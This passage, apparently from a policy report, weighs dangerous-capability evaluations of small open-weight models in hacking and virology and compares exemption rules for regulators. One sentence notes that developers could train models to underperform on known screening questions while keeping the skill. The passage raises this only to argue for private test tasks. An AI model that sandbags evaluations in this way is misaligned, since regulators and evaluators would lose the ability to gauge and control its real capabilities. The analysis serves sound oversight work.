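| Margin | Succeeds on 3 networks after one hint | 23 points below a strong expert |
| Reopen if | New software lets it succeed on any network without a hint | Any version scores above 50% |

All 300 attempts in the cyber test failed, but the five attempts on each network are alike, so the evaluator counts only 60 independent failures. That puts the upper bound on the success rate at about 5%, compared with 1% if all 300 had been independent. If the programmers attacked 100 similar companies, a 5% success rate would give them a better than 99% chance of getting through at least once. The test does not show that they would succeed, but it is far too small to rule that out.

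Two programmers could well work out the hint themselves, so for these attackers the evaluator should record the three successes as a rate of 3 in 60 with human help, rather than treat them as a sign of how much margin remains. The evaluator should also run the public model with the same hint.

The cyber case therefore depends mostly on comparing the small model with models that are already available. A public model succeeds on 25 of the 60 networks without help, and $10,000 is enough to rent hardware for it, so the small model would add little to what these attackers can do. The evaluator still has to compare the small model with others that run at home. Suppose it solves 70% of simple hacking tasks and the best existing home model solves 72%. The evaluator could then claim that the small model gives a beginner no more help than models people can already download, but not that it gives no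 help. If no existing home model had scored above 40%, the small model's 70% would be a reason to investigate further.

In biology, the fine-tuning has to go well beyond the published experiments. O'Brien and colleagues showed that their filtered models resisted training on about 300 million tokens. At the price in the Princeton study, $10,000 buys about 2,200 hours on an H100, enough to train one of these models on more than 100 billion tokens, over 300 times as much. A graduate would probably run out of useful virology text long before running out of money, so the quality of the evaluator's text collection matters more than the computing budget.

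After that training, the model scores 40%. OpenAI gives 63% as a strong expert's score on a test of this kind, and the retrained gpt-oss-120b, whose weights have been public since August 2025, scored higher. Withholding the small model would therefore deny the graduate little. This case is stronger than the one for cyberattacks because the model is clearly worse than an older public one at a skill the graduate needs.

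However, the possible harm is also much greater, and a test of know-how doesn't measure how well a model runs biological design software, which a coding model may do well. The evaluator should test that separately, with the software installed and its manual available. If the model can use the software as well as a much larger one can, filtering out virology has not removed the whole risk. The evaluator would then have to consider whether a graduate could judge the results and make what the software designed.

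### Three designs for an exemption

A regulator cannot ask for a full safety case for every small model, so it needs a simpler rule for deciding which ones to leave unrestricted. The three main types of rule lead to different mistakes.

| | Size or compute alone | Cheap screening test | Exempt until evidence of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models it frees | Small ones trained for hacking, distilled from stronger models or built for biology | Those with dangers that the screen misses | All of them, until somebody notices |
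| Harmless models it burdens | Large ones without dangerous skills | Capable ones that fail the screen | Very few |
| Who pays | Developers of large models, and victims of dangerous small ones | Developers or the public | Victims, and anyone who tests voluntarily |
| Later fine-tuned versions | Stay exempt | Exempt if the screen allowed for the changes | Stay exempt until evidence appears |

An exemption by size or compute is the easiest to apply, because a developer can look up the number. Size is relevant to risk, since *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found that dangerous capability rises with size within one model family once the safeguards are removed. Özcan and colleagues also accept size as a proxy, and note that some of the ten most downloaded open text models in 2025 were about 400 times larger than others. But the rule is least reliable for specialised models, because fine-tuning on exploits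 barely changes a model's size or training compute.

A screening test lets the regulator spend money where the risk is higher. On the invented figures used earlier, giving every model a $2,000 screen and fully evaluating only those that fail costs an average of $12,000 per harmless model, compared with $200,000 for fully evaluating every model. The screen could use simple hacking tasks, a short biology test and a modest amount of fine-tuning. Its cut-off has to be well below the danger line, because a cheap test will miss some of what a model can do. Good security models made for defenders will therefore often fail the screen, and their developers will face delays even if the public pays for the tests.

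The screen must also cover the right dangers, so models trained on biological sequences need their own test. If the screen's questions are public, they will soon appear in training data and raise scores without necessarily raising ability, which burdens harmless models by making them look dangerous. Developers might also train models to do badly on the known questions while keeping the skill, so the regulator needs some private tasks.

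Exempting every model until evidence of danger appears burdens developers least. The July 2026 industry letter, which Microsoft and Nvidia signed, leans toward this approach and asks for protections tied to what is "real and demonstrated". The approach suits models that are plainly weaker than older public ones, but it makes nobody responsible for looking for that evidence. A security company may test a popular model for publicity and ignore a more dangerous one that few people have heard of. If the evidence comes from an attack, investigators may never identify the model, and even if they do, the regulator cannot recall the weights.

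Fine-tuned versions are a problem for all three designs. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that an evaluation covers only the model tested. People can turn a model that passed into many that would fail, and no mechanism exists for checking those before use. Screening every version is unrealistic, because screening the 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family at $2,000 each would cost about $303 million.

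A regulator can avoid most of that cost by having the evaluator fine-tune the original model before screening it. If the model stays below the cut-off after $10,000 of hostile training, the result gives some assurance about versions that people make with similar methods and less money. A developer would need a new screen only after going further, for instance by spending more, distilling from a stronger model or training on a large private collection of exploits. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a form that would help, on which developers record whether they repeated safety tests after distillation and compared the results with the original model. Someone building a hacking tool in private would not fill it in, so the original model's exemption has to be safe even if that person never reports anything.
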